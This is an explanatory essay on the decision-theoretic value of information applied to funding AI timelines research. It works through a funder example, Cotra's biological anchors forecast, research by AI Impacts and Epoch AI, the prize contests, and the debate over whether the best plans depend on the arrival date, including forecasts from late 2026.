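# The value-of-information case for research on AI timelines

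## When is research on AI timelines worth paying for?

AI timelines are estimates of when artificial intelligence will reach some stated level of ability, usually given as a probability for each coming year. Many forecasters use artificial general intelligence (AGI) as the level, roughly AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. The grantmaker Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, uses transformative AI, meaning AI that brings a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. A related question is how long AI will take to go from roughly human-level to far beyond it, a period called takeoff. A shorter takeoff would leave less time to react.

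Since 2016, Open Philanthropy and other funders worried about advanced AI have paid for research on AI timelines, mainly because they think better estimates could change how people spend money and choose careers. That is a claim about the value of information, which decision theorists have known how to calculate since the 1960s.

### The definition

The value of information is how much a person can expect to gain by learning something before choosing, instead of choosing now. *Value of Information* (Jackson, Presanis and colleagues, 2017) traces the first detailed account to Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer's work in 1961 (*Applied Statistical Decision Theory*, reissued in 2000). In 1966 Ronald Howard defined the value of perfect information as the most that someone would pay to learn the truth before acting, and *A Graph-Theoretic Analysis of Information Value* (2013) uses the same definition.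 This value can't be negative, because a person who learns the truth can still do what they would have done without it.

For someone who cares only about the average outcome, and is indifferent to risk, the price comes from a subtraction. Akinlotan, Warne and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond expected values*, who work on conservation decisions, write the expected value of perfect information (EVPI) like this:

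$$\text{EVPI} = \mathbb{E}_s\big[\max_a V(a,s)\big] - \max_a \mathbb{E}_s\big[V(a,s)\big]$$

Here *a* is an action open to the chooser, *s* is a possible state of the world, and *V(a, s)* is how good the outcome is if the chooser takes *a* in state *s*. 𝔼ₛ means an average over the states, weighted by the chooser's present credence (probability) in each, and "max" with *a* beneath it means taking the action with the highest value. The chooser learns the state before picking the best action in the term left of the minus sign, but must pick one action for all states in the term right of it.

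### A funder with two options

Suppose a funder can spend its money now on work that produces results quickly, or use it to build capacity by training people and founding organizations, which takes longer to produce results. Toby Ord points out in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026) that most capacity-building projects do less good than quicker ones over a three-year span, but can do very well over longer spans. In the invented figures below, timelines are either short or long, and the good done is measured in arbitrary units.

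| | Timelines are short | Timelines are long |
|---|---|---|
| Spend now | 10 | 5 |
| Build capacity | 4 | 9 |

At 50% credence in short timelines, spending now is worth 7.5 on average and building capacity is worth 6.5, so the funder should spend now. A funder that learned the timeline before choosing would get 10 if it was short and 9 if it was long, which averages 9.5. Perfect information is therefore worth 9.5 − 7.5 = 2, and no study of timelines can be worth more than that.

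Spending now and building capacity are equally good at 40% credence in short timelines. Above 40% the funder should spend now, and below it the funder should build capacity. Perfect information is worth the most at 40%, where its value is 2.4, and that value falls as the funder becomes surer in either direction. At 90% credence, spending now is already worth 9.5, and perfect information would raise that to 9.9, a gain of only 0.4.

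Real studies are fallible, so they need a second formula, for the expected value of sample information (EVSI):

$$\text{EVSI} = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\max_a \mathbb{E}_{s|x}[V(a,s)]\big] - \max_a \mathbb{E}_s\big[V(a,s)\big]$$

The new symbol *x* is the study's result. The inner average, 𝔼 with subscript *s|x*, uses the credences the chooser would hold after seeing that result. The outer average, 𝔼ₓ, is over all the results the study might produce, weighted by how likely the chooser thinks each one is before the study.

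A funder with 50% credence in short timelines is considering a study that is right 70% of the time, whether timelines are short or long. The two possible results are equally likely. If the study finds that timelines are short, the funder's credence rises to 70% and it spends now, as it would have without the study. If the study finds that they are long, the credence falls to 30%. Building capacity is then worth 7.5 and spending now is worth 6.5, so the funder switches to building capacity and gains 1. There is a 50% chance of this, so the study's expected value is 0.5.

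If the study is right only 55% of the time, a result of "long" lowers the funder's credence in short timelines to 45%. That is still above the 40% at which the choice flips, so the funder spends now whatever the result. The funder has learned something about AI, but the study is worth nothing because it can't change the decision. For a funder who starts at 50%, a study has value only if it is right more than 60% of the time.

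Even the 70% study leaves the decision unchanged half the time, which averages don't show. Akinlotan and colleagues give an example from conservation where this matters. Testing for disease at a site where ecologists might release frogs should add about 10 frogs to the population on average, but there is a 40% chance that it adds none.

A study can cost less than the value of perfect information and still not be worth buying. *The Relationship Between Perfect and Imperfect Information in a Two-Action Risk-Sensitive Problem* (Bickel 2008) describes an oil company that can buy a $2 million seismic survey before deciding whether to drill. Perfect information about the well would be worth almost $4 million, and the survey's results have a correlation of 0.5 with the well's true value. For a company indifferent to risk, by Bickel's formula, the survey is worth about $0.8 million, well under half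 its price.

The 10, 5, 4 and 9 in the table are averages over everything else the funder doesn't know, such as how hard it will be to make advanced AI safe. Jackson and colleagues define the "expected value of partial perfect information" as the expected gain from learning one unknown exactly while the rest stay unknown. This is the right upper limit on the value of timelines research, because a funder could know exactly when advanced AI will arrive and still back the wrong safety projects.

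### What the case needs

Timelines research is worth paying for only if the funder is unsure when advanced AI will arrive and has options whose ranking depends on that date. The research must also move the funder's beliefs toward the truth while the choice is still open. The gain must exceed the full cost of the research plus any harm from its side effects.

AI timelines are very uncertain. Ord's forecast for transformative AI has a median of 2038 and an 80% range from 3 to 100 years away. Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027* and a well-known proponent of short timelines, has a median of 2030 for AI that matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, with an 80% range that starts in 2027 and ends after 2050. But more uncertainty does not always make information more valuable, according to a 1974 result cited by Bickel. The value of information also depends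 on how firmly a person holds a credence. Askell (2017), in *The Moral Value of Information*, compares a coin that nobody has tested with a coin that someone has flipped a million times, with heads about half the time. The sensible credence in heads is 50% for both, but five heads in a row should shift it considerably for the untested coin and hardly at all for the other. Askell calls the easily moved credence less resilient. A funder whose 50% credence has held up through years of argument should expect less value from the next report than one who chose 50% for lack of a better estimate.

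People disagree much more about whether the ranking of options depends on the date. Elmore (2025), in *Enough about AI timelines*, argues that most new forecasts make no difference to anyone with a strong plan, and that a plan every small update can upset is probably a bad one. Elmore leads PauseAI US, which campaigns for a halt to the development of frontier models, and thinks a pause is the right demand across a wide range of timelines. The arithmetic supports this argument. If the funder's table had a third option worth 9 whatever the date, the funder would take it at 50% credence. The value of perfect information would drop from 2 to 0.5, and the 70% study would become worthless, because even a result of "short" would make spending now worth only 8.5.

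The arithmetic can't show that such an option exists. Levin, replying to Elmore, lists choices that seem to depend on the date: whether to build ties with the current US administration, whether to go to graduate school, when philanthropists should spend, and whether safety research on today's models will apply to the ones that matter. Forethought's researchers also find, in *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), that different resources do best at different dates. They judge that efforts to prevent an AI takeover have the most leverage (good done per unit of effort, if that scenario is the real one) on timelines of 2 to 10 years, with direct work strongest toward the short end and funding toward the long end. Neel Nanda's position in the same exchange fits the example well. He thinks the difference between 2, 5, 20 and many more years matters to decisions, but much finer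 distinctions often don't.

The requirement that research move belief toward the truth is stricter than it sounds, because the formulas assume that the funder knows how reliable the study is. Suppose the funder trusts a study at 70% when it is no better than a coin toss. Half the time the funder will switch to building capacity without good reason and lose 1 by doing so, for an average loss of 0.5, not counting what it paid for the study. A funder that is already confident in one answer also needs very good evidence. If it has 90% credence in short timelines, a result of "long" can change its choice only if the study is right more than 93% of the time.

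Waiting for research can also reduce the value of a funder's spending. Ord thinks the uncertainty about timelines is very unlikely to lift until the events happen, which rules out waiting for near-perfect information. Even waiting for imperfect information can cancel out the benefit of having it. If the funder must hold its money until the 70% study reports, and the delay lowers the value of spending in a short-timelines world from 10 to 9, the gain from the study shrinks from 0.5 to 0.15. If the delay lowers it to 8, the funder would do better to act at once without the study. This problem is particular to questions about dates, because lost months do the most harm when timelines are short. A funder can avoid much of the loss by commissioning the research early, or by spending part of its budget while the work goes on.

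Whether a study is worth its price depends partly on the size of the budget its answer can steer. Askell imagines a doctor who prescribes a new drug that is equally likely to add 2 years of life or 10, when older drugs add 5 on average. A $5,000 trial would let the doctor go back to the older drugs if the new one proved weak. This would gain each patient an average of 1.5 years of life, including every patient who comes later. Likewise, a large funder has more reason than a small one to pay for an answer, because it makes many grants that depend on the same question.

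Funding decisions should also account for harm caused by publishing the research. titotal, a commenter in the exchange with Elmore, worries that investors who come to believe in short timelines, without also coming to fear advanced AI, will fund the race to build it. Ben West, the corresponding author of a paper on the subject, had the same worry before publication but saw little sign of such harm afterward. Venture capitalists who took an interest mostly wanted to back start-ups that build on existing language models, and West noticed no jump in Nvidia's share price. This is weak evidence that the harm is small, because it is one author's impression and West acknowledges that the people who got in touch may not have been typical.

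### Persuading other people

Timelines research may improve a funder's own choices, but people also value it because it might convince others that advanced AI could come soon. Levin gives this reason, saying that people who have followed AI for years may already expect drastic change within the decade, but most people who could make important decisions do not. Levin adds that empirically grounded forecasts have already drawn attention from governments. Elmore doubts that forecasts are a good way to persuade people, and thinks they create panic and invite quibbling over dates when the public mainly needs to hear that AI is dangerous and what to do about it.

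Research can provide one of the two benefits and none of the other. A funder that is already certain of short timelines gets nothing from more research by either formula, yet it might gladly pay for a report that persuades a minister. The value of that persuasion depends on what the minister does next, which may be helpful or may be to subsidize a national AI project. A funder that wants to choose better has no reason to care which answer the research gives, whereas one that wants to raise the alarm hopes for short timelines and has no use for a finding of long ones. Persuasion by forecast can also backfire. Ord warns that when people attach a single year to their predictions and the year passes quietly, others will stop taking them seriously.

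### How effective altruists use the phrase

Much of this debate takes place within effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. The EA Forum's entry *Value of information* defines the term strictly, as depending on how likely the information is to change a decision and how much better the new decision would be. In practice, people often use the phrase more loosely. Askell's treatment of the drug trial meets the strict definition, because it names a decision that the result could reverse. But the talk later suggests that information might almost be a cause of its own for effective altruists, because so much about which causes do good is uncertain, the movement will have a long time to use the answers, and easy discoveries remain. By that reasoning, research on nearly any important question that few people have studied looks worth funding,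 even if nobody says which decision the answer would change.

Some writers use "value of information" more broadly. Nikola, tlevin and colleagues (2023), in *Getting Actual Value from "Info Value"*, describe student organizers who run unusual programs "for the info value", without much hope of success, and warn that such trials teach anything only if the organizers run them well and share what they find. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, use "value of information" to measure how far a forecaster expects the answer to one question to shift their probability that AI will cause human extinction by 2100. Among eight expert forecasters, a question about large-scale deaths from AI scored 6.34% of the maximum, and a question about machines reaching parity with human intelligence scored 0.14%. These figures indicate what would change the forecasters' minds, but they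 would equal the value of information in Raiffa and Schlaifer's sense only if someone's best choice changed in step with the probability of extinction.

Some effective altruists have formally calculated the value of information, and the result can be disappointingly low. *Value of Infomation, an example with GiveDirectly* considers how to divide money among charities assessed by the evaluator GiveWell, and finds "very little value" in knowing exactly how cost-effective one of them is. Cook (2022) attempted the same kind of calculation for AI timelines in *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule*, using a model of how fast a funder should spend.

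## Why did funders pay for this research, and what did they get?

In May 2016, Open Philanthropy was about to make the risks of advanced AI a major priority. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the organization and led it at the time, gave part of the reason in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016). He thought there was at least a 10% chance of transformative AI within 20 years, or by 2036. He wrote that AI risk would probably have been a focus area even without this belief, but would not have been such a high priority.

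Karnofsky was fairly confident that the most thorough investigation possible would put the chance at 10% or more, and highly confident that it would find at least a 1% chance. In Askell's terms, the 1% was more resilient than the 10%. Karnofsky was in effect predicting that more research probably wouldn't change how highly AI risk was prioritized, so the research would be useful mainly if he was wrong.

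He had little published evidence to go on. The survey he thought most useful, from 2014, implied a 10% chance that AI would be able to do most human jobs as well as a typical person by 2024 (the median answer) or 2034 (the mean). But he suspected the experts had answered without much thought. He relied more on long discussions with three friends who worked in the field, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt, and acknowledged that they were early in their careers and not a representative sample. Nobody had written down most of these conversations, so he didn't expect the post to convince many readers.

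### Why Open Philanthropy reopened the question

Two years later, in 2018 and early 2019, Open Philanthropy's staff were working out where a much larger budget should go. Its main donors, Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, want to give away their fortune within their lifetimes. The staff divided the budget among three "worldviews", which favor protecting the long-run future, helping people alive today, and helping animals. Ajeya Cotra, a research analyst there, worked on "worldview investigations", research into how much money each worldview should get. In 80,000 Hours' *Ajeya Cotra on worldview diversification and how big the future could be*, a podcast interview from early 2021, she recalled that AI timelines seemed the most urgent of the empirical questions that could affect the budget. Open Philanthropy also wanted to rely less on trust in Karnofsky's earlier conversations.

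In *Forecasting Transformative AI*, Filan (2021) asked Cotra which decisions depended on the forecast. She said the most important question was whether there was a good case that transformative AI had a chance in the tens of percent of arriving within 10 to 20 years. If so, Open Philanthropy would give more to AI risk relative to other threats to humanity's survival, and more to such threats relative to other causes. It could also back more specific projects, because it could guess which institutions would build transformative AI and what kind of system it would be.

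Cotra said that if there had been no plausible case for transformative AI within 30 years, Open Philanthropy would have moved toward work that takes a generation to produce results, such as programs for high school students, long efforts to influence political parties, and broad education in careful reasoning. It would have talked less about AI, because it would have needed to reach people "whose kids might be AI researchers in 25, 30 years".

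This is a real example of the choice between spending now and building capacity. Open Philanthropy was already betting on shorter timelines, so a finding of long ones would have changed its plans more than a finding of short ones. Cotra also wanted the research to help persuade other people. She told Filan that a good case for the 10-to-20-year range would be "persuasion relevant", because Open Philanthropy could not bring others on board by saying it knew too little to rule out an early date.

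### How the biological anchors forecast works

Cotra planned a fairly simple review of the arguments made by Open Philanthropy's technical advisers, but it grew into a draft of more than 200 pages that took her from about May 2019 to July 2020. *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra 2020) estimates when a developer could afford enough computation to train a single AI model that would transform the world if many copies of it were put to work. "Transform" here means making the world economy grow about ten times faster, doubling every two and a half years instead of every 25.

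The first step is to estimate how much computation the training would take with the methods of 2020. Cotra measures it in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is one piece of arithmetic such as an addition. For most of her estimates she uses this formula:

$$\text{Training FLOP} = F \times H \times K P^{\alpha}$$

*F* is how much computation the model performs per "subjective second", the time the model takes to process as much as a person processes in one second. *H* is the "effective horizon", roughly how many subjective seconds of experience it takes to tell whether a change to the model has made it better or worse. The last term is how many such stretches the model needs. It grows with *P*, the model's number of adjustable values (parameters), at a rate set by *K* and *α*. Cotra estimated *K* and *α* from theory and from the behavior of existing systems.

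Cotra based *F* on the human brain, which performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second by her colleague Joe Carlsmith's central estimate. She raised this tenfold because human designs tend to be less efficient than natural ones, as with cameras and eyes. She thought this outweighed the fact that a transformative model need not do everything a brain does. She was much less sure of *H*, and thought anything from one second to several years was plausible. A model that learns by predicting the next word gets feedback almost at once, but one that must learn to master new skills might need months of experience before each piece of feedback.

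Cotra therefore used three versions of this calculation, with short, medium and long horizons, and three other comparisons with biology. These six "anchors" appear below with Cotra's weights and the median requirements from Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors*, a summary of her work.

| Anchor | Median training FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime: what one brain computes from birth to age 32, adjusted upward | 10²⁸ | 5% |
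| Short horizon: 1 second to 17 minutes | 10³² | 20% |
| Genome: as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon: 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Long horizon: 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁷ | 15% |
| Evolution: everything nervous systems have computed since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| More than any anchor implies | – | 10% |

Cotra checked these against what companies could already afford. AlphaStar, a system that plays the video game StarCraft, took about 10²³ FLOP and $1 million to train. If that much computation were enough for a transformative model, she reasoned, some company would probably have built one. She ruled out any requirement below AlphaStar's and lowered the probability of the next few powers of ten. AlphaStar was also one reason she thought evolution's total computation would probably be enough. Training it took less computation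 than she estimated evolution used in one second, yet it was far more capable than the earliest animals with neurons.

The second step is to estimate when someone could afford the training. Cotra assumed that better algorithms would halve the computation required every two to three years, and that the price of computation would halve about every two and a half years. She also assumed that spending on the largest training runs would rise quickly until 2025 and then double every two years. She set a limit on each trend. Spending, for example, could not exceed 1% of the largest country's GDP.

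While all three trends last, the computation a developer can effectively buy grows about tenfold every two and a half years. Estimates that span some 22 powers of ten can therefore still give a usable forecast. For example, the long-horizon median is 100,000 times the short-horizon median, but growth at that pace would cover the difference in 12 or 13 years.

The probability of transformative AI by a given year is the share of Cotra's weighted estimates that a developer could afford by then. This comes to about 8% before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100, with a median of 2052, which she rounded to 2050. She thought the method overestimated the probability in early years, because it leaves out obstacles such as regulation and shortages of training data, and underestimated it in later years, because researchers would probably have found other routes by then.

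The research gave Open Philanthropy a written argument that outsiders could criticize. In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, Karnofsky called it the "biggest non-trust-based input" into his timelines. Cotra put the chance of transformative AI by 2036 at about 15%, which was consistent with Karnofsky's 2016 estimate of "at least 10%" and so supported the bet Open Philanthropy had already made.

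### Cotra's revision and Davidson's work on takeoff

In early 2021 Kokotajlo, whose median was then about 2032, asked whether convincing everyone to move from 2050 to 2032 would matter much in practice. Cotra replied that it would change Open Philanthropy's priorities, and that its staff were working on projects that might convince them of much shorter timelines. In 2022 she moved her own median from 2050 to 2040 and raised her probability for AI arriving by 2036 from about 15% to 35%.

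Her most important reason was that she now thought a less capable model would be enough. In 2020 she had pictured a model that could do almost any job a person can do remotely, especially scientific research. She now thought it only needed to automate most of the work of AI research, because the resulting systems could quickly build others that could do the rest. Programming also seemed easier to learn from short tasks, which made the lower, short-horizon estimates of training compute more plausible.

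Other changes also moved her estimate earlier. Deep learning had kept improving with scale, and AI had beaten forecasters' expectations on some tests. Cotra also found that she had underestimated how much computation a dollar bought in 2020 by a factor of nearly ten. At the pace of her original trends, correcting that mistake alone moves the date about two and a half years earlier. She still expected her estimates to fluctuate, and was unsure how much shifts of this size mattered to decisions. Even the revised date may be too late. According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Cotra got most of her premises right, but a date in the 2050s no longer seems plausible.

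The 2020 forecast treated hardware, algorithms and spending as trends that would continue regardless of what AI could do. Tom Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, studied what happens when AI starts to speed up its own development. The main question of his 2023 report, according to Open Philanthropy's *Key Writings on AI Development From Our Staff*, is how long AI will take to go from readily automating 20% of cognitive tasks to automating 100%. The answer matters to a funder because some work, such as testing safety methods on very capable systems, may be possible only in that interval.

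### AI Impacts

Open Philanthropy's own staff wrote these reports, but outside groups also worked on the subject. Katja Grace, who runs one of them, AI Impacts, described its purpose in *AI's Future and Impacts with Katja Grace*, an interview with Filan. She hoped better answers to large questions about AI would show people which projects to reduce the risks were worth doing. For example, if AI is likely to improve explosively once it reaches human level, any work people want done has to happen before then, whereas they can leave more of it until later if progress will be gradual.

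AI Impacts breaks such questions into smaller ones that it can answer with evidence, often from history. To learn how often technologies improve in sudden jumps, its researchers have studied even technologies far removed from AI, such as the cotton gin. Grace doubts the common claim that AI programs pass quickly from below human level to above it. Chess programs started at about amateur level and took roughly 50 years to beat the best players.

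The group is better known for surveying AI researchers. In 2016 Grace and colleagues wrote to people who had presented work at two leading machine-learning conferences the year before, and about 20% replied. Their combined answers implied a 50% chance that within 45 years, or by about 2061, machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. When the question was about automating every occupation, the time to a 50% chance rose to about 120 years.

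Grace thinks the two questions should have had much the same answer. Forecasts also varied with where researchers had been undergraduates. Those who had studied in Asia expected machines to outdo people at every task in 30 years, while those who had studied in North America expected it to take 74. Grace told Filan that such gaps should considerably reduce confidence in the results, though an average over many ways of asking might still be informative. So a funder could hardly use the survey to choose between a 20-year plan and a 50-year one.

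It was more useful for persuasion, which was one of Grace's reasons for doing it. People who wanted to show that drastic change from AI was not a crazy idea could now point to a large group of researchers instead of a list on someone's blog. AI Impacts also chose its projects partly by how much the answers might change its own views on the big questions. That is a sensible way to run a research group, but someone else then has to work out which decisions depend on those views.

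### Epoch AI

Epoch AI collects data that forecasts like Cotra's depend on, such as the computation used to train AI systems, its cost, and what those systems can do. In its summary of her work, for instance, it reported that an influential OpenAI analysis, *AI and Compute*, had overstated how fast this computation was growing.

Epoch AI says it wants to inform "high-stakes decisions on AI", and it prefers partners who make such decisions, especially governments. It doesn't recommend policies. If a government were considering a rule for models trained with more than a certain amount of computation, Epoch AI might estimate how many developers the rule would cover, and the government would judge whether that was too many. The decisions Epoch AI wants to inform go far beyond how Open Philanthropy spends its budget, and most of them are made by people who aren't paying for the research.

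The grants have grown more than tenfold since 2022. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists $1.96 million from Open Philanthropy in June 2022, $6.9 million in April 2023, $4.1 million in April 2024 and $8.5 million in April 2025. The largest, $22.7 million, came in October 2026, after Open Philanthropy had become Coefficient Giving. With some smaller grants, the total is about $47.8 million.

Not all of this money went to timelines research. Some of it paid for a public tracker of data centers and for improvements to FrontierMath, a test of AI's mathematical ability, and most of the rest was general support. Epoch AI also acknowledges that many of its projects may help to advance AI, and it has worked for OpenAI, Google DeepMind and investment firms. Anyone who shares titotal's worry about encouraging investors would have to weigh that risk against the benefit to governments.

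### Prizes for changing a funder's mind

Two funders offered money to anyone who could change their beliefs. The first was the FTX Future Fund, a grantmaker financed by people at the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. In September 2022, Nick Beckstead of the fund announced prizes for essays that moved its probabilities past set thresholds. He counted AGI as having arrived if AI changed the world as profoundly as it would if programs could do anyone's job for $25 an hour or less.

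| Claim | Starting credence | $500,000 for moving it to | $1.5 million for moving it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity loses control of AGI and suffers an existential catastrophe, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 15% | 7% or 35% | below 3% or above 75% |
| AGI arrives by January 1, 2043 | 20% | 10% or 45% | below 3% or above 75% |
| AGI arrives by January 1, 2100 | 60% | 30% | – |

The fund also offered smaller prizes, including $200,000 for any essay that became the standard reference on one of these claims, even if it changed nobody's mind. A panel of forecasters with strong track records could award some prizes that the fund's staff had withheld.

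Beckstead's justification was close to a value-of-information argument. He wrote that if the fund was badly wrong about AI, finding out would change how it spent "hundreds of millions of dollars (or more)". Even the largest prize was less than 1% of that. He asked for big shifts in probability because they would have clearer consequences for the fund's work. FTX filed for bankruptcy that November, before anyone could find out whether the prizes were good value. The Future Fund's team resigned, and Beckstead added a note saying that the fund was very unlikely to pay.

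A large change in belief can leave a decision unchanged. The funder in the earlier example switches its choice at 40% credence in short timelines. If its credence started at 20%, an essay that lowered it to 2% would earn $1.5 million under Beckstead's rules, but the funder would keep building capacity. If its credence started at 38%, an essay that raised it to 42% would reverse the funder's choice, but would be unlikely to earn a large prize because the shift is so small.

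Open Philanthropy (2023) then ran a smaller contest, partly to encourage people who had begun essays for the Future Fund to publish them. It offered $225,000 in six prizes of $25,000 to $50,000 for essays on the chance of AGI by 2043 or the chance of catastrophe if AGI arrived by 2070. Judges gave 67% of the weight to whether an essay raised considerations that changed their beliefs, and 33% to whether it clarified concepts. Their own probabilities for AGI by 2043 ranged from about 10% to about 45%, so they could disagree about whether an essay offered anything new.

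All the contest's judges worked for Open Philanthropy. David Thorstad, commenting on the announcement, asked for a broader panel because the organization and the effective altruists around it had unusual views about AI. Jason Schukraft, replying for Open Philanthropy, shared the concern about groupthink but said the aim was to update the staff's own thinking, which outsiders were less able to judge. But a persuasive essay with a false conclusion would also change the staff's thinking, and the judges could not check in 2023 whether a forecast for 2043 was right.

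The contest drew 135 entries. In *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, Schukraft (2023) stressed that the judges didn't accept every argument in the winning essays, and that other judges might reasonably have picked different ones. Only one of the six winning essays was mainly about when AI would arrive. In it, Basil Halperin, Zachary Mazlish and Trevor Chow argued that financial markets were not pricing in transformative AI within 30 years. Open Philanthropy separately gave the Forecasting Research Institute $75,000 for a tournament on threats to human survival. Schukraft called the tournament the best recent challenge to Open Philanthropy's views on AI. He did not name any grant that Open Philanthropy would now make differently.

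## How much do the best choices depend on the date?

If the same grants are best whenever advanced AI arrives, a better forecast can't improve the choice of grants. Miles Brundage, who worked on AI policy at OpenAI, argued in 2022 that nearly all the useful work was the same across the range of dates he considered reasonable. He agreed that people should act differently if AGI is one year away than if it is a hundred years away. But within his range, he thought it was urgent on any date for AI companies to find better ways to assess the risks of their systems and to coordinate with one another, for governments to start on serious regulation, and for both to have competent staff.

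Brundage had also seen that a good forecast could be of little help. Between 2020 and 2022, he and his colleagues were highly confident that AI would become much better at producing text and images, and it did. They still had to study each system once it existed, because some of its risks were impossible to foresee, and they had to alert people who had ignored the forecasts. But a date is more useful to a funder choosing between a three-year project and a twenty-year one than it was to a policy team waiting for the next model.

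Carl Shulman, another researcher on AI risk, replied that some purchases, such as funding a preferred AI lab at the cutting edge, could use up nearly all of effective altruists' money. If a purchase does good only when AGI arrives within ten years, doubling the probability of that doubles what a funder should be willing to pay. Brundage conceded that this was a good counterexample, but suspected that if such a plan was a mistake, it would be for some other reason, such as speeding up competition between labs.

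Shulman also pointed out that the prospect of AGI reduces the value of slow projects in other fields. Suppose a technology will take 30 years to have its effect, and the median date for AGI is 20 years away. AGI will then probably arrive first, so the technology is worth less than half what it would otherwise be. This assumes that AGI would make the technology pointless, which is more plausible for some technologies than others.

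A Forethought note gives smaller examples by comparing worlds in which AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. Outreach to high school students is worth much less in the 2027 world, and so is support for junior politicians, who need years to reach influential offices. Detailed plans for reducing risk with existing techniques are worth more in that world. In most of these examples, the value of the work differs between 2027 and the later dates, but in few does it differ between 2035 and 2045. Brundage may therefore be right about distant dates but wrong about near ones.

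### How near does the date have to be?

In 2022, John Wentworth, who researches alignment (how to make AI systems pursue what people want), estimated that it would take about 18 months to implement the field's best current idea, run some basic tests and deploy it, even allowing for delays. He argued that until AGI is that close, researchers should look for better ideas and a deeper understanding, whether they have 10 years or 100.

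He thought the date also mattered for training decisions, but over a longer period of about five years. A brilliant student may need three to five years of study before making important progress, while an experienced researcher can contribute immediately but may have little room to improve. If AGI is more than five years away, the field should invest heavily in students.

One commenter objected that some research, such as work on defining what an agent is, becomes useful only after many years, while better methods of confining an AI might soon gain a few weeks. Wentworth disagreed and called this a crux. He expects most important progress to come from solving problems that many approaches share, which would help both short-term and long-term work. If he is wrong, researchers have to choose between slow and fast projects, and the date matters even if it is well over 18 months away.

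Other commenters said that timelines help researchers decide which kind of AI to study. If AGI arrives within ten years, it will probably resemble today's models, but if it takes longer, a different design may reach AGI first. Methods for understanding the inner workings of today's models might then fail completely. Wentworth agreed that the design was very important, but thought people should investigate it directly instead of estimating a date. One commenter replied with a thought experiment in which humanity loses the ability to make chips. AGI would then take longer, and the delay itself would give researchers time to discover other designs. So knowing the date would help somewhat in predicting the design, though an alignment researcher would probably learn more from studying designs. Another commenter warned that such a study could also show AI companies how to improve their systems.

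Wentworth applied the same reasoning to Shulman's large purchases. He expected that if someone bought up the world's AI chips and the companies that make them, prices would rise within months, production would increase within about two years, and new companies would enter the market within about five. The purchase would therefore gain only a few years, and would start to look clearly worthwhile only if AGI were about five years away.

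### Forecasts in late 2026

In 2022 Wentworth said that most forecasters were very confident AI would not take off within 18 months. Several forecasters now think it might. In November 2026 METR, an organization that measures what AI systems can do, estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. Days later, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. They mean roughly that a company would choose AI researchers alone over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. They put the chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work arrives before 2028 at 35% to 65%. Kokotajlo, a co-author, gave his median of 2030 for AI that matches top experts before this revision.

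Other forecasts are later. During 2026, the median forecast on Metaculus, a forecasting website, put the first general AI system in November 2030, and the middle half of the distribution ran from March 2028 to October 2036. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May. The survey defined AGI as AI that could outdo 90% of professionals at nearly all the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree AGI existed before 2100. Assuming that would happen, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039.

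Counting from December 2026, Wentworth's 18 months end in mid-2028 and his five years at the end of 2031. Lifland and colleagues expect a superhuman researcher before mid-2028. The Metaculus median falls before the end of 2031, with about a quarter of the probability before mid-2028. Only the institute's experts put most of their probability after 2031. By Wentworth's argument, the date therefore matters more than it did in 2022. A funder that trusts the experts should train students and pay for new ideas, while one that trusts Lifland and colleagues should pay engineers to get the best existing ideas working.

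Wentworth accepted that his 18 months would shrink if AI sped up the engineering. But even if they shrank to nine months, they would run until September 2027, and in one of Lifland and colleagues' simple extrapolations, the superhuman researcher arrives in July or September of that year.

There are good reasons to doubt the earliest dates. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, observes that METR measured only the acceleration of AI research. AI could automate that research and still fall short of experts in other fields, for example because it lacks data from them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, but thinks that ignoring the possibility of superintelligence that year is clearly a mistake.

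Another critic of timelines research argued that it matters whether the chance of AGI by 2050 is 1% or over 10%, but matters much less whether it is one third or two thirds. Someone replied by asking about the difference between a 50% chance by 2050 and a 50% chance by 2027, which is now close to the disagreement between forecasters.

### Plans that survive a new forecast

Forecasts also change often. In Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo's median for AI that could replace a company's software engineers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months. People who rebuilt their plans after every change would get little done. Elmore has seen people give up projects that might peak in 2029, then spend months looking for something faster that turns out to be worse. They treat the median as a deadline, although a median forecast leaves a 50% chance that AI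 arrives later. A project can also do good before it peaks.

Benjamin Todd, whose articles argue for short timelines, agreed that people shouldn't revise their plans every month. But he thought the change between 2022 and 2024 was large enough to matter because it made general recruitment into effective altruism less attractive relative to direct work on AI. Elmore replied that career planning was one of the better reasons to think about timelines, but that choosing interventions based on them was a mistake.

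Levin's examples of graduate school and the timing of philanthropy concern both. If the main decisions are only a few years away, the arguments for spending time on study and for saving money are weaker. The value of public communication also depends on the date, because a speech in 2025 is more useful if the people who eventually make the decisions still remember it. Another commenter, OscarD, said that people who want political influence should specialize in Republicans if transformative AI arrives before January 2029, because Democrats have about an even chance of holding the presidency after that.

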